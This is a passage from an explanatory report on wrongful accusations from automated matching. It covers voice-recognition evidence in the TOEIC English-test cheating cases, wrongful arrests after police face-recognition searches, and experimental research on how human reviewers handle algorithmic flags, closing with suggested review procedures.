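These groups were places to look for people who had been wrongly accused, though belonging to one did not prove that a person was innocent. One official could have gone through the first group's files in a few weeks. The Home Office had spotted 293 duplicate entries, which ETS corrected, and had studied the spread of marks at each centre. But the auditors found no sign that it had looked for people whom ETS had wrongly accused. The department told the auditors that a definitive answer would have required a manual review of case files. Reviewing a random sample of a few hundred files would have given a useful estimate.

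### Whose recording was it?

Even a perfect voice match shows only that the same person spoke in two recordings. To accuse a candidate, the Home Office also had to know that the recording was made under her name, on that day and at that centre. Lawyers call the record of who held a piece of evidence, and what they did with it, the *chain of custody*.

For TOEIC, the chain linking a recording to a candidate began with test centre staff, some of whom were criminals. In 2016 computing experts told the Upper Tribunal, which hears second appeals in immigration cases, that the file names did not explicitly link a recording to a candidate and that there were no audit logs. The audio files also lacked their original time, date and place stamps. One student told the auditors that the Home Office had accused him over a test in Leicester, but that he had taken the test in London that day. He had bank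 records to show where he was, but officials replied that he could still have used a stand-in.

Many candidates eventually obtained a clip and found that the voice was not theirs. This was weak evidence of cheating, because an innocent candidate would also hear someone else's voice if ETS or the centre had attached the wrong file to her name. ETS could have checked for mix-ups by asking some of the accused for a fresh voice sample and searching for it in all the recordings from the same session. If an accused candidate's voice had turned up under somebody else's name, a mix-up would have been the likely explanation.

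A dishonest centre could also have swapped recordings on purpose. In the "hidden room" method, candidates sat at computers in one room while stand-ins took the same tests in another, and the centre submitted only the stand-ins' answers. Some candidates said they had known nothing about it. Peter Sommer, one of the computing experts, thought a candidate would probably notice if someone controlled her computer remotely, because she would see the cursor moving by itself. He also thought accidental errors in sending the results were very unlikely. His main complaint was that nobody could rule out mistakes, though he accepted that he could not identify one that had occurred.

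### The evidence of mass cheating

The best evidence for the Home Office was the candidates' marks. In the speaking tests that ETS declared invalid, 92 per cent of candidates scored as fluent and about half as highly fluent, even though most of them needed the test to show that they could cope with a course in English. The results that ETS classed as questionable were skewed in much the same way, whereas the few people it cleared had an ordinary spread of marks, similar to that in a rival company's exam. Because the marks did not depend on the voice software, they are independent evidence that cheating was widespread.

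By April 2019, criminal investigations had led to trials of 31 people from six organised groups and 25 convictions. One group controlled three colleges in Manchester, which charged about £750 for a test that normally cost £180. ETS had classed 1,052 of the colleges' 2,039 tests as invalid and the other 987 as questionable. Evidence from surprise inspections, computers and documents confirmed that the group had been supplying stand-ins, so ETS's suspicions about these colleges were well founded.

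The National Audit Office concluded that there had been cheating on a large scale. But neither the marks nor the convictions are much evidence that a particular candidate cheated. Someone with excellent English would get the same high score as a stand-in, and even a centre that sold fraudulent passes may have had a few honest candidates. At a judicial review in January 2017, the Home Office's representatives conceded that neither ETS's verdict nor the expert evidence could prove on its own that a particular person had cheated.

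### What the courts made of it

Judges in these cases had to decide whether the Home Office had proved its accusation against one person, on the balance of probabilities. Their view of the general evidence changed a good deal over the years. In *SM and Qadir* (2016), decided before ETS began releasing recordings, the Upper Tribunal found "multiple frailties" in the Home Office's evidence. It held that the evidence was only just strong enough to require an answer from the two appellants, and then believed their accounts. Later that year, in *MA*, the tribunal heard the computing experts' doubts but ruled against a man whose account it found false.

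The Home Office's clearest victory was *DK and RK* (2022), in which the Upper Tribunal held that the evidence was "amply sufficient" to prove cheating unless the accused person had a good answer to it. According to the High Court's summary, the tribunal saw no proper basis for putting the false positive rate above 3 per cent and regarded chain-of-custody errors as a theoretical possibility. The Home Office still had to prove its case, but a bare denial would seldom defeat it. The judges also took into account that thousands of other candidates had cheated, which made each accusation more plausible. Another panel reached the same view in 2024, after hearing more about hidden rooms.

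The tribunal gave weight to ETS's good reputation and its lack of a motive to exaggerate the fraud. EIN's *New decision departs from SM and Qadir* (2022), a report on an immigration law website, describes a BBC investigation broadcast after the hearings had ended. ETS staff had told the Home Office that they found organised cheating almost two years before *Panorama*, and that managers worried about losing fees had blocked attempts to close some centres. This makes ETS's reputation a poor reason to trust its records. It doesn't show that ETS had a motive to exaggerate, because a company that hides fraud to protect its income isn't necessarily likely to invent it.

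The tribunal also decided a narrower question than the one the Home Office faced in 2014. If up to 3 per cent of invalid results were wrong, any one of them would still be far more likely right than wrong, which is enough to meet the civil standard of proof. But the 33,663 invalid results could include about 1,000 innocent people. The judges found no detailed evidence of errors, but nobody had run the tests that could have produced it. A tribunal has to decide on the evidence the two sides bring, while a ministry can collect more before it cancels thousands of visas.

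The Home Office still relies on the voice results. Its caseworker instructions, *Educational Testing Service (ETS)* (2026), state that ETS was able to determine accurately which tests a stand-in had taken. They also state that an appellant can still rebut the accusation, but must do more than assert their innocence.

In June 2026 the High Court limited what the Home Office can do after losing such an appeal. Naveed Khan had taken his speaking test at Darwin College in November 2011, on a day when ETS classed 79 per cent of the college's tests as invalid. The voice on his recording was not his. He had to go to Pakistan to appeal, and in 2019 a judge who had heard him cross-examined by video link found that he had taken the test himself. The Home Office did not appeal and later granted him permanent residence, but when he sued for damages, it accused him of fraud again.

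Mrs Justice Heather Williams ruled that it could not. Under a rule called *issue estoppel*, a party may not reopen a question that a court or tribunal has already decided between the same people. The Home Office argued that *DK and RK* had changed the law, but she found that the decision might not have altered the outcome of Khan's appeal and that its findings of fact would not be admissible in his damages claim. The Home Office also produced scores from a test Khan took 13 days before his papers at Darwin College. He had scored 315 for listening and 255 for reading, each out of 495, compared with 495 and 425 at the college. The scores are real evidence against him, but the Home Office could have obtained them for the 2019 hearing and had not used them. She therefore upheld the finality of the tribunal's decision without re-examining whether Khan cheated.

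The same rule protected a second claimant, Ashiqur Rahman, after a tribunal judge found the accusation against him unproved. Garden Court Chambers, whose barristers represented the claimants, says this is the first time the High Court has applied issue estoppel in this way to an immigration tribunal's decision. It expects the ruling to make similar claims easier.

The third claimant, Mosaraf Hossain, lost. The day before his appeal hearing in November 2019, the Home Office gave him permission to stay, which ended the tribunal's power to decide the appeal. He went to the hearing anyway, hoping a judge would clear his name. Because no tribunal ruled on the accusation, the Home Office may still argue that he cheated in a test he took in June 2012 and never used in an immigration application.

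## Keep later evidence independent of the match: wrongful arrests after face recognition

When police arrest someone after a face match, they often have a second piece of evidence, such as a witness who picked the same person out of a set of photographs. In the known wrongful arrests, this evidence was usually worth very little because it depended on the same resemblance that had produced the match.

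### From a blurred picture to an arrest

A police face search starts with a *probe image*, usually a still from a security camera. The software compares it with a database of mugshots or driving licence photographs and lists the faces it rates most similar. Scientists have not agreed on what counts as a match. Software makers therefore differ widely in how many faces they show and how closely these resemble the probe, according to a 2024 newspaper article in the AI Incident Database. An examiner or detective then chooses a face from the list. To confirm the choice, police may show a witness a photo line-up, which mixes the suspect's picture with pictures of several *fillers*, who are not under suspicion.

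Detroit police arrested Robert Williams after a face search linked him to the 2018 theft of watches from a shop. They had sent a blurred still from the shop's video to the Michigan State Police, whose search returned his expired driving licence photograph, according to *Williams v. City of Detroit* by the ACLU, which represented him. *Arrested by AI* (2025), a Washington Post investigation of police face searches, adds that a trained state examiner picked him out of hundreds of possible matches. She later testified that she had "loved" the similarities in his facial hair, lips and cheeks.

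Detroit detectives then showed a line-up to a security contractor, who chose Williams. The contractor had not been in the shop and knew the thief only from the same poor video. A detective obtained a warrant without telling the magistrate about these weaknesses. In January 2020, officers arrested Williams in front of his wife and daughters and held him for thirty hours. The case against him consisted of three comparisons, by the software, the examiner and the contractor, all based on the same footage. If the thief looked like Williams on that video, all three were likely to be wrong.

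### Why the line-up is not independent

A line-up is meant to test a suspicion that police formed from other evidence. Suppose they suspect a man of theft because his car was parked outside the shop. If he is innocent, there is no reason he would look more like the thief than the other people in the line-up do, so a witness is unlikely to single him out. But face recognition software selects a suspect because he looks like the thief, so he will stand out even if he is innocent, since the others probably look less like the thief. "Of course they're going to pick him," said Gary Wells, a psychologist who studies mistaken identifications, who told the Washington Post that police may effectively trick a witness this way.

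The invented figures below show how much this matters. Both suspects start with a 9 per cent chance of guilt, like each of the eleven candidates in the earlier example of a large face search.

| Why police suspect him | Witness picks him if guilty | Witness picks him if innocent | Chance he is guilty once picked |
|---|---|---|---|
| His car was outside the shop | 60 per cent | 10 per cent | 38 per cent |
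| Software found his face similar | 60 per cent | 50 per cent | 11 per cent |

In the bottom row, the identification raises the chance of guilt by less than two percentage points, even though the witness may sound just as sure. In a fair procedure, the officer does not know which picture shows the suspect and so cannot steer the witness towards it. But the witness still sees one face that a computer selected because it looked like the culprit.

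Police near St. Louis ran a face recognition search on a poor image and then steered the victim toward one of the results. In December 2020, two men beat a security guard at a railway station. Months later, detectives searched more than 250,000 mugshots using a grainy still of one attacker, who wore a hood and a surgical mask. The search returned several people, including Christopher Gatlin, whom nothing else connected to the attack. The guard had a brain injury and told officers that he remembered very little. When they showed him six photographs, he first pointed to another man. An officer urged him to think about the attacker's complexion and to imagine both that man and Gatlin in a stocking cap, and the guard then chose Gatlin.

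A judge watched the body-camera recording in February 2024 and threw out the identification, and prosecutors dropped the charges the next month. By then Gatlin had spent 16 months in jail, according to the Post, or about 17, according to Biometric Update's *Amazon Rekognition faces scrutiny in false arrest lawsuit*.

Detectives who compare the two faces themselves have the same difficulty as the witness, and they also know which answer the software gave. A single match can also start to look like several pieces of evidence as it passes between investigators. Yu and Wessler, of the ACLU, describe how this happened to Kimberlee Williams, an Oklahoma grandmother who had never been to Maryland. Someone had impersonated bank customers in three Maryland counties. A member of an email list for police and private investigators ran a picture of the thief through face recognition and sent back Williams's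 name.

Williams spent six months in jail. The bank's investigator had told police in the first county that the name came from face recognition, but told police in the other two counties only that the thief was "recognized" as a suspect in the first county's investigation. The evidence behind that investigation was one search by a person on a mailing list and some officers' opinion that the faces looked alike, but detectives in the other two counties appeared to have an earlier police inquiry to rely on.

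### Alibis and identity papers

On 8 January 2026, police in Southampton arrested Alvi Choudhury, a 26-year-old software engineer, for a burglary in Milton Keynes, about 100 miles away. His solicitor, Gould, gives the fullest account in *How My Client Alvi Choudhury Was Wrongfully Arrested*. Choudhury had no convictions. Police had a picture of him, more than four years old, only because they had wrongly arrested him in 2021 after someone attacked him on a night out, according to Liberty Investigates' *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary*. He offered evidence of work meetings in Southampton on the day of the burglary, but officers took him into custody. They released him almost ten hours later, after the officers who came to interview him agreed that he was not the man in the picture of the suspect.

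Thames Valley Police, which had requested the arrest, does not dispute that the arrest began with a match. In a statement quoted in *Mistaken arrest victim says police were laughing*, the force apologised for the arrested man's distress and said the arrest was based on the investigators' "own visual assessment" after the face search. It cited this assessment in response to a complaint of racial profiling. The assessment is a weak safeguard against a false match because the officers were looking again at the same resemblance.

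In Florida, police had an alibi and used the match to dismiss it. They suspected Robert Dillon of trying to lure a child away from a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach. He told them he had been more than 300 miles away, but the software had matched his photograph to an image of the suspect, according to CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition*. The authorities later cleared him, and in June 2026 he sued the city's police and others. (CBS News calls him Richard and dates the arrest to 2023; Yu and Wessler give his first name as Robert and the date as August 2024.)

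Software at a casino in Reno, Nevada, matched Jason Killinger to a man the casino had banned, but Killinger was carrying a driving licence that showed he was someone else. According to Biometric Update's *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training*, a police officer suggested that an employee of the state licensing department might have conspired to produce the licence. A detective later watched video of the banned man and saw that he was not Killinger. Court records show that she was then ordered not to write a report on her conclusion that the arrest was wrongful.

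### The checks police skipped

The Washington Post identified 75 American police departments that use face recognition, and 40 of them shared records of arrests. Records from 23 departments were detailed enough to show whether officers had looked for other evidence, and 15 of those 23 had arrested people without any independent evidence connecting them to the crime. Most of these arrests broke the department's own rules. One police report described an uncorroborated result as a "100% match".

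The 23 departments are not a random sample, and an uncorroborated arrest can still be of the right person. The Post found four uncorroborated arrests in Florence, Kentucky. One suspect pleaded guilty to theft, and the other three cases were still open when the article appeared. But the reporters also examined eight arrests known to be wrongful, and concluded that basic police work would probably have cleared most of those people before they were arrested. Yu and Wessler give similar details for several of those cases and for later ones.

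| Person arrested | What police could have checked |
|---|---|
| Nijeer Parks, New Jersey, 2019 | DNA and fingerprints from the scene pointed to another man |
| Michael Oliver, Detroit, 2019 | He had tattoos covering his arms |
| Porcha Woodruff, Detroit, 2023 | She was eight months pregnant |
| Jason Vernau, Miami, 2024 | The time of his transaction at the bank |
| Trevis Williams, New York, 2025 | He was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the suspect |

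In Vernau's case, unlike the others, the software was right. He was the man in the bank's video, but he was there to cash a genuine cheque for $1,500. The bank had mistakenly sent police his picture instead of one of the person who had cashed a fraudulent cheque for $36,000, and nobody had checked that the picture showed the culprit. As with the voice recordings in the English test cases, police needed to know where the file came from before they used it to identify a suspect.

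### Why the counts differ

The Post counted eight wrongful arrests in January 2025. Yu and Wessler listed fourteen in spring 2026. By September, Clare Garvie of the Policing Project, a research group at New York University, knew of at least sixteen, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *How did an AI facial recognition match land a Tennessee grandmother in jail for months?*. Some of the increase comes from new arrests, but much comes from old ones that took years to become known. Kimberlee Williams, for example, was arrested in 2021. Yu and Wessler's list includes thirteen people who were arrested before the Post published its count, including Vernau and a Kentucky man named Alain Vizcay Osorio.

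The counts also depend on their definitions. Yu and Wessler count people whom police arrested because of an *erroneous* result, which would exclude Vernau. All three counts cover only the United States, so none includes Choudhury.

Nobody knows how many wrongful arrests have followed face recognition matches. When the Post investigated, only seven states had laws explicitly requiring police to disclose a face search, and few departments kept records of these searches. The complaint against Gatlin said only that he "has been identified". Another Post investigation, also in the AI Incident Database, found that police had arrested hundreds of people after face searches and that many never learned of the search. The sixteen known cases are therefore a minimum, and a count of known cases does not give an error rate.

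### Is the software or the police to blame?

Civil liberties groups blame both, but stress that the software is unreliable and makes more mistakes with some groups than with others. The evidence of uneven accuracy is good. Gould cites results that the British Home Office published in December 2025, in which searches for Asian men produced false positives 5.3 per cent of the time and searches for white men produced none. According to Liberty Investigates' *The rise of facial recognition policing*, Thames Valley Police wrote to Choudhury that his arrest "may have been the result of bias within facial recognition technology". That statement is hard to reconcile with the force's public emphasis on its officers' own judgement, though the software and the officers may both have contributed to the arrest.

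The race of the people wrongly arrested is weaker evidence about the software than it looks. Seven of the eight people the Post identified were Black, but that number also depends on whom police search for. In Detroit in 2020, all but four of the 115 people in the probe images were Black, so most of the people wrongly arrested there would have been Black even if the software were equally accurate for everyone.

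The trade press tends to defend the technology. Biometric Update's *Problem with police use of facial recognition isn't with the biometrics* argues that the police usually make the mistake, and that the software is if anything "too good at its job", because it finds people who look very like the suspect. The different responses of two neighbouring police forces in North Dakota partly support this. Both saw the same match between a bank thief and Angela Lipps, who lived about 1,200 miles away in Tennessee. West Fargo's police declined to seek charges because nothing corroborated the match. Fargo's police obtained a warrant, and Lipps spent nearly six months in jail. These details come largely from her lawsuit, but in March 2026 Fargo officials acknowledged errors in the investigation.

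Police practice seems a more direct cause of these arrests than the software, since in every known case someone could have prevented the arrest by checking something other than the face. But software quality still matters, because a less accurate system sends police more innocent names, and careless officers will act on some of them. In Reno, a former casino guard swore that up to half of the system's alerts were false, while the security director put the share at around 10 per cent. Police would still need other evidence even with better software. If the culprit is not in the database and the system still returns its closest candidates, a more accurate system may return an innocent person who looks even more like the culprit.

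### When "only a lead" is not enough

Many police forces already have a rule that a match is only a lead and cannot justify an arrest by itself. St. Louis had one when detectives pursued Gatlin, and national guidance in England contained one when police arrested Choudhury. Detroit's police oversight board adopted one in 2019, but officers still arrested Woodruff in 2023. Detectives can comply with these rules on paper just by adding a line-up. The match is then no longer the "sole basis" for the arrest, even though the line-up may have added almost nothing.

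American courts have begun to consider what police owe a suspect identified by face recognition. Osorio, the Kentucky man, spent time in jail in 2024 on suspicion of cheque fraud before he showed that he had not been at the bank. He sued a detective in Florence, the same town where the Post had found four uncorroborated arrests. In November 2026, a federal judge refused to dismiss the case and wrote that police may not arrest someone on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). The judge also found good reason to think that no magistrate would have issued the warrant if the detective had explained how he identified Osorio. The ruling is an early one, and the detective denies wrongdoing.

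### What changed in Detroit

Williams's lawsuit ended in June 2024 with a payment of $300,000 and new rules on line-ups and arrest warrants. The ACLU's *Summary of Detroit Facial Recognition Settlement Agreement (Williams v. City of Detroit)* (2024) lists the main rules. After a match, detectives must find independent, reliable evidence linking the person to the crime before they hold a line-up. They may never request an arrest warrant based only on a match and a line-up. The detective must document the other evidence, and two supervisors must approve it.

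A line-up may not use the photograph that the software returned. The witness sees one picture at a time, says how confident she is, and does not learn that a search took place. Analysts must record how many other photographs of the same person were in the database but were not returned as possible leads. This is a clever requirement, because if the software returns one old picture of a man but misses three others, that is some evidence against the match. A federal court can enforce the agreement for four years.

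Detroit police now run facial recognition searches far less often, according to figures from the local news site BridgeDetroit, Biometric Update's *Tighter policies lead to fewer facial recognition searches for Detroit police*, and the Detroit Police Department's *Weekly Report on Facial Recognition* (2026).

| Period | Searches | Searches that produced a lead |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 115 | 60 per cent |
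| 2021 | 136 | |
| 2023 | 100 | |
| 2024 | 28 | |
| 2025 | 9 | 1 |
| 2026, to 5 April | 1 | 1 |

The department attributes the fall in searches to the rules it introduced in August 2024 after the settlement. The rules probably explain part of the fall, but searches were already declining by 2023. CBS News reported that in August 2023, after Woodruff's case became public, the police chief announced that detectives would need evidence beyond the technology.

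Yu and Wessler list no wrongful arrest in Detroit after Woodruff's, which is encouraging but only weak evidence that the new procedure works. The department's searches up to 2023 led to three known wrongful arrests. It ran 351 searches in just the three earlier years shown in the table, so there was at most one known wrongful arrest for every 117 searches. At that rate, the 38 searches since the start of 2024 would probably have led to none even under the old rules. The reform has reduced mistakes mainly by reducing the number of searches, and nobody can yet tell whether each search is safer.

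The department also has no figures on how many searches led to an arrest or conviction, so nobody can say how many culprits the old system caught or how many may now be missed. The settlement also required an audit of past warrants, which could show how often detectives had relied on a match alone. The department told BridgeDetroit in April 2026 that it had finished the audit, but did not immediately provide a summary.

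### Try to rule the person out first

A culprit and an innocent lookalike have similar faces, so more evidence about the face does little to tell them apart. They are much less likely to share a height, a set of tattoos and an afternoon in Milton Keynes. Detectives should therefore look for evidence that could exclude the suspect before they look for evidence that could confirm the match. A sensible procedure would be:

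1. Before the search, confirm that the picture shows the culprit and that enough of the face is visible. Write down what else is known about the culprit, such as height, build, tattoos and the exact time and place of the crime. Once officers have seen a candidate, they may remember the culprit as more like him.
2. When the search returns a name, check it against those notes. Find out where the person was, look at other photographs of him, and wait for any fingerprint or DNA results.
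3. If nothing rules him out, look for a link to the crime that does not depend on his appearance, such as stolen goods or payment records.
4. Hold a line-up only after finding such a link, with a witness who saw the culprit in person and an officer who does not know which picture is the suspect's.
5. Tell the prosecutor and the magistrate that the name came from a face search, and include anything that counts against the match.

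Investigators should check an alibi before asking a witness to identify the suspect. A witness's choice makes investigators more confident, and they may then treat the alibi as a lie to expose. Checking the alibi first also saves work, since a single phone call to an employer may end the inquiry. The same order suits other tools. A lecturer with a flagged essay should look at its draft history before asking a colleague whether it sounds like a chatbot, because the colleague may react to the same predictable prose that triggered the detector.

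Police can often begin with records that a suspect does not control, such as his height at a previous arrest or an employer's timesheets. Calling him early can warn him to destroy evidence, and any alibi he gives still needs checking because guilty people may invent one. Failing to rule someone out is not evidence that he did it. For example, police first approached Gatlin eight months after the attack. He thought he had been at home with his family that day, but he could no longer be sure and had nothing to prove it.

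## Design the human review: what experiments show

Many institutions promise that a person will check each flag before they penalise anyone. In the face recognition arrests, police officers checked the matches, often more than once. Whether a check helps depends on how well the reviewer can tell wrong flags from right ones. The table below shows what happens to 100 flags, 30 of them wrong, under different kinds of review. The figures are illustrative and do not come from a study.

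| Reviewer | Wrong flags dismissed | Right flags dismissed | Total overruled | Wrong flags upheld | Share of upheld flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 | 30 | 70 per cent |
| Careful | 18 | 2 | 20 | 12 | 85 per cent |
| Deferential | 6 | 0 | 6 | 24 | 74 per cent |
| Guessing | 6 | 14 | 20 | 24 | 70 per cent |

The careful reviewer dismisses 60 per cent of the wrong flags, which leaves 12 innocent people accused. The deferential reviewer dismisses 20 per cent and leaves 24. The guessing reviewer dismisses as many flags as the careful one, but she is equally likely to dismiss right and wrong ones, so the flags she upholds are no more reliable than the original 100. A review makes flags more reliable only if the reviewer dismisses wrong ones at a higher rate than right ones.

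### People who see the tool's answer

*Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* (Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin, 2020) reports an experiment in which 376 paid volunteers took a paper test with 12 difficult pairs of faces. Some volunteers judged the pairs unaided. The others saw each pair with a label, "same person" or "different people", that supposedly came from a computer or another person. The researchers gave every pair both labels equally often, so the labels were right half the time and contained no information.

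The labels still influenced people. Volunteers wrongly judged photographs of two different people to show the same person 25 per cent of the time when the pair was labelled as the same person, 17 per cent when it was labelled as different people, and 19 per cent when it had no label. Volunteers could tell faces apart just as well with labels, but the labels changed how alike two faces had to look before volunteers called them a match. In a borderline case, a label could move a volunteer from "not sure" to "somewhat certain".

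Labels attributed to a person had as much effect as labels attributed to a computer, although more volunteers said they distrusted identifications made by other people than by a computer. A colleague's conclusion may therefore sway a second reviewer as much as a score would. The test was short and the volunteers were not trained examiners, so the size of the effect may differ in professional work. *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions* (Barragan, Howard and colleagues, 2022) found that labels had more influence when masks covered part of the face, which suggests that people rely on a tool more when a case is hard.

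Advice can also make people more accurate. *Deepfake detection by human crowds, machines, and machine-informed crowds* (Groh et al., 2022) reports two online studies with 15,016 participants. In one, 304 paid participants judged whether a video was a deepfake, saw a leading detector's prediction, and could then change their answer. People who saw the prediction were more accurate than people alone or the detector alone, but wrong predictions often made them less accurate.

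The combination probably helped because people and the detector made different mistakes. For example, disrupting the way people process faces made participants less accurate but had little effect on the detector. The videos came from a contest that predates today's video generators, so people and detectors may do worse on current fakes.

The broadest evidence comes from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. The results are in standard deviations, so that tasks with different scoring can be compared. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64, but worse than the better of people or AI alone by 0.23. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both, and it beat people alone by 0.46. When the AI was better, adding people made the result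 worse by 0.54.

Two tasks from the same research team show the difference. The AI was right 73 per cent of the time on both.

| Task | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying birds | 81 per cent | 90 per cent |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55 per cent | 69 per cent |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves. But the results varied widely between experiments, and the researchers could explain only some of the variation.

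Spotting fake reviews is an authenticity judgement, and text detectors have a similar advantage over human readers. The leading ones do much better than the admissions officers Isley and colleagues tested. A lecturer who only rereads a flagged essay may therefore make the result worse. She is more likely to help if she has evidence the detector lacks, such as the student's drafts. In the face and video experiments, people saw only the material the software had judged, so the results do not show how much a better-informed reviewer could add.

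### Trials from 2025 and 2026

Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, had 129 Americans compare 78 pairs of faces. Participants first decided alone, then saw a simulated matching system's answer and gave a final answer. The researchers made six of the system's answers wrong and told participants, truthfully, that the system was right 92.3 per cent of the time.

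The system made people more accurate, especially when they had seen the faces for only two seconds. But on average they still did worse than the system alone. When the system was wrong, its answer made them less accurate than they had been unaided. Participants could not look at the faces again after seeing the system's answer, though a real reviewer usually could. An earlier version of the experiment, with faces that proved too easy, showed the same pattern, but the effects were not statistically significant.

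Other recent trials found that people often reject good advice. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) asked 373 people to judge statements about events such as car accidents and operations. Half of the statements were lies. Participants saw the verdicts of a fictitious AI lie detector that was right either 54 or 89 per cent of the time. They followed the more accurate version more often, but departed further from verdicts given with more confidence, especially accusations of lying.

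Given one lie and one true statement, the more accurate version would have rated the lie as more suspicious about 90 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent for people using it. Loconte and colleagues suggest that people overestimate their own ability to spot lies and dislike accusing others. This reluctance protects liars as well as honest people, because participants were poor at telling which accusations were wrong.

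People may be less reluctant to follow an algorithm's accusation if they asked for its verdict. Loconte and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people who chose to consult a lie-detection algorithm were more likely to follow its accusations than people who received its predictions automatically. The same may be true of a lecturer who runs an essay through a detector because she already suspects the student.

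In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the public and cadets at the US military academy at West Point made an identification and then received AI advice. The public switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 9.0 per cent of cases, and the cadets in 3.9 per cent. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted wrong advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a trial with pathologists, AI led participants into errors in about 7 per cent of cases. Time pressure did not make these errors more frequent, though there may have been too few of them to detect a change.

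These percentages probably understate the risk in ordinary reviews, because both trials count only people who gave their own answer and then switched to a wrong one. A lecturer who sees the score before she reads the essay has no earlier answer to switch from, so this method would not count her mistake.

### Green's argument against relying on reviewers

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 laws, policies and other documents that call for people to oversee government algorithms. He argues that these policies fail to protect people and also make bad tools easier to adopt. His argument runs roughly as follows:

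1. Governments allow the use of risky tools on condition that a person oversees them.
2. This protects people only if the overseer can tell when the tool is wrong.
3. Most research suggests that overseers cannot do this reliably. They follow wrong advice and overrule right advice.
4. Training and better design can only partly solve the problem. An institution adopts a tool because it outperforms the staff, and then asks the same staff to check it.
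5. The tool's faults therefore remain, but it looks safe because a person is involved, and that person gets the blame when it fails.

For the third premise, Green cites experiments and field studies. Police in London who used live face recognition judged its matches correct at three times the actual rate. American judges, by contrast, often overruled algorithms that recommended releasing defendants before trial, and tended to be harsher towards Black defendants than white defendants with the same risk score. Green also cites experiments in which explaining an algorithm's recommendation led people to trust it more even when it was wrong.

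Green uses a Wisconsin case about a score that predicts reoffending to show how oversight makes a tool look acceptable. The state's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider the score at sentencing because they could still use their own discretion. It then upheld the defendant's sentence because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that if a score may only support sentences that judges would have given anyway, there is no reason to use it.

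Green uses Robert Williams's wrongful arrest in Detroit to show how blame is shifted. The city's police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work" and said face recognition had not failed. According to Green, the chief had also admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. The detectives could have prevented the arrest, but the department's leaders chose the system and decided how detectives would use it.

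Green proposes that agencies justify a tool in writing before they adopt it. The justification would include evidence that the proposed oversight works, and agencies would submit it for public approval. In his view, they should improve or abandon an algorithm that is too unreliable to use without frequent corrections.

### How far the argument holds

One reply is that the experiments tested the wrong people. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, compared nine studies that found automation bias with four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers on tasks unconnected to their lives, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Two used people with relevant expertise but gave them tasks outside their normal work. When experts did something close to their real jobs, three studies found much weaker automation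 bias and four found none. (These groups add up to ten studies with automation bias, not nine, so the survey may have counted one twice.)

This is encouraging, but it rests on only a few studies, which also differed in other ways. Experts have also failed outside the laboratory. Michigan's fraud investigators repeated the computer's mistakes with averaged wages in their own jobs.

Green's third premise therefore seems too broad. People improved on the AI when they classified birds, and seeing a detector's prediction helped participants judge deepfakes. But his objection to using oversight as a justification holds even if some reviewers are good. A university that has not tested its reviewers cannot know whether they catch 60 per cent of wrong flags or 20 per cent. Until it tests them, having reviewers is a poor reason to adopt a detector it would otherwise consider too unreliable.

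### Keeping the judgements separate

Green considers it promising to have people make a preliminary decision before they see an algorithm's suggestion. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) studied a method that keeps the human and AI judgements apart altogether. A person and an AI system each judge the case, and if they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person judges the case without seeing the AI's answer and breaks the tie.

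If each person is right with probability $p$, the AI is right with probability $q$, and their mistakes are unrelated, the method's accuracy is

$$pq + p^2(1-q) + pq(1-p)$$

The first term covers cases where the first person and the AI are both right. The second covers cases where only the first person is right and the tiebreaker agrees with her, and the third covers cases where only the AI is right and the tiebreaker agrees with it. If people are right 70 per cent of the time and the AI 80 per cent, the method is right 83 per cent of the time, better than either alone. But if people are right only 51 per cent of the time and the AI 87 per cent, as in one study of fake hotel reviews, the method would be right about 70 per cent of the time, roughly 17 percentage points less than the AI alone.

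Berger and colleagues tested the method on ten existing datasets with more than 41,000 human judgements, including judgements of deepfakes from Groh and colleagues. Separate judgements were more accurate than judgements made with AI advice in all ten datasets, by about 4.5 percentage points overall. The advantage came from how each method resolved disagreements between the first person and the AI.

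| Who resolved the disagreement | Right answer when the AI was right | Right answer when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The first person, after seeing the AI's advice | 34 per cent | 80 per cent |
| A separate tiebreaker | 71 per cent | 47 per cent |

The AI was right in 77 per cent of all cases, so the tiebreakers did better overall. When it was wrong, people who had already reached the right answer usually kept it, while a tiebreaker new to the case often made the same mistake as the AI. If a detector wrongly flags a student's essay and the lecturer thinks the student wrote it, a tiebreaker could side with the detector and leave the lecturer outvoted.

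A university that considers false accusations much worse than missed cases should therefore respond to such disagreements by looking for further evidence rather than taking a majority vote. If it finds none, it should drop the case, although this will let some students who cheated go unpunished.

The method also takes more work, because 22 to 49 per cent of cases in the ten datasets needed a tiebreaker. Berger and colleagues simulated the method by combining answers people had already given, so the study does not show how well it would work in a busy office. A real tiebreaker would probably know the case was disputed, which might affect her judgement.

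### A procedure for the reviewer

The evidence supports a procedure along these lines:

1. Mix some unflagged cases into the reviewer's queue. Hiding the score does little if she knows that every essay in front of her has a flag. The unflagged cases also give her a chance to notice what the tool missed.
2. Ask her to record what she thinks, how sure she is and why, before she sees the score.
3. Show her the score and its error rates together with any evidence that the tool did not use.
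4. Let her dismiss the flag on her own authority, and allow enough time to examine the whole case.
5. If her first view conflicts with the score, look for more evidence. Anyone who gives a second opinion should do so before seeing the score or the first reviewer's conclusion.
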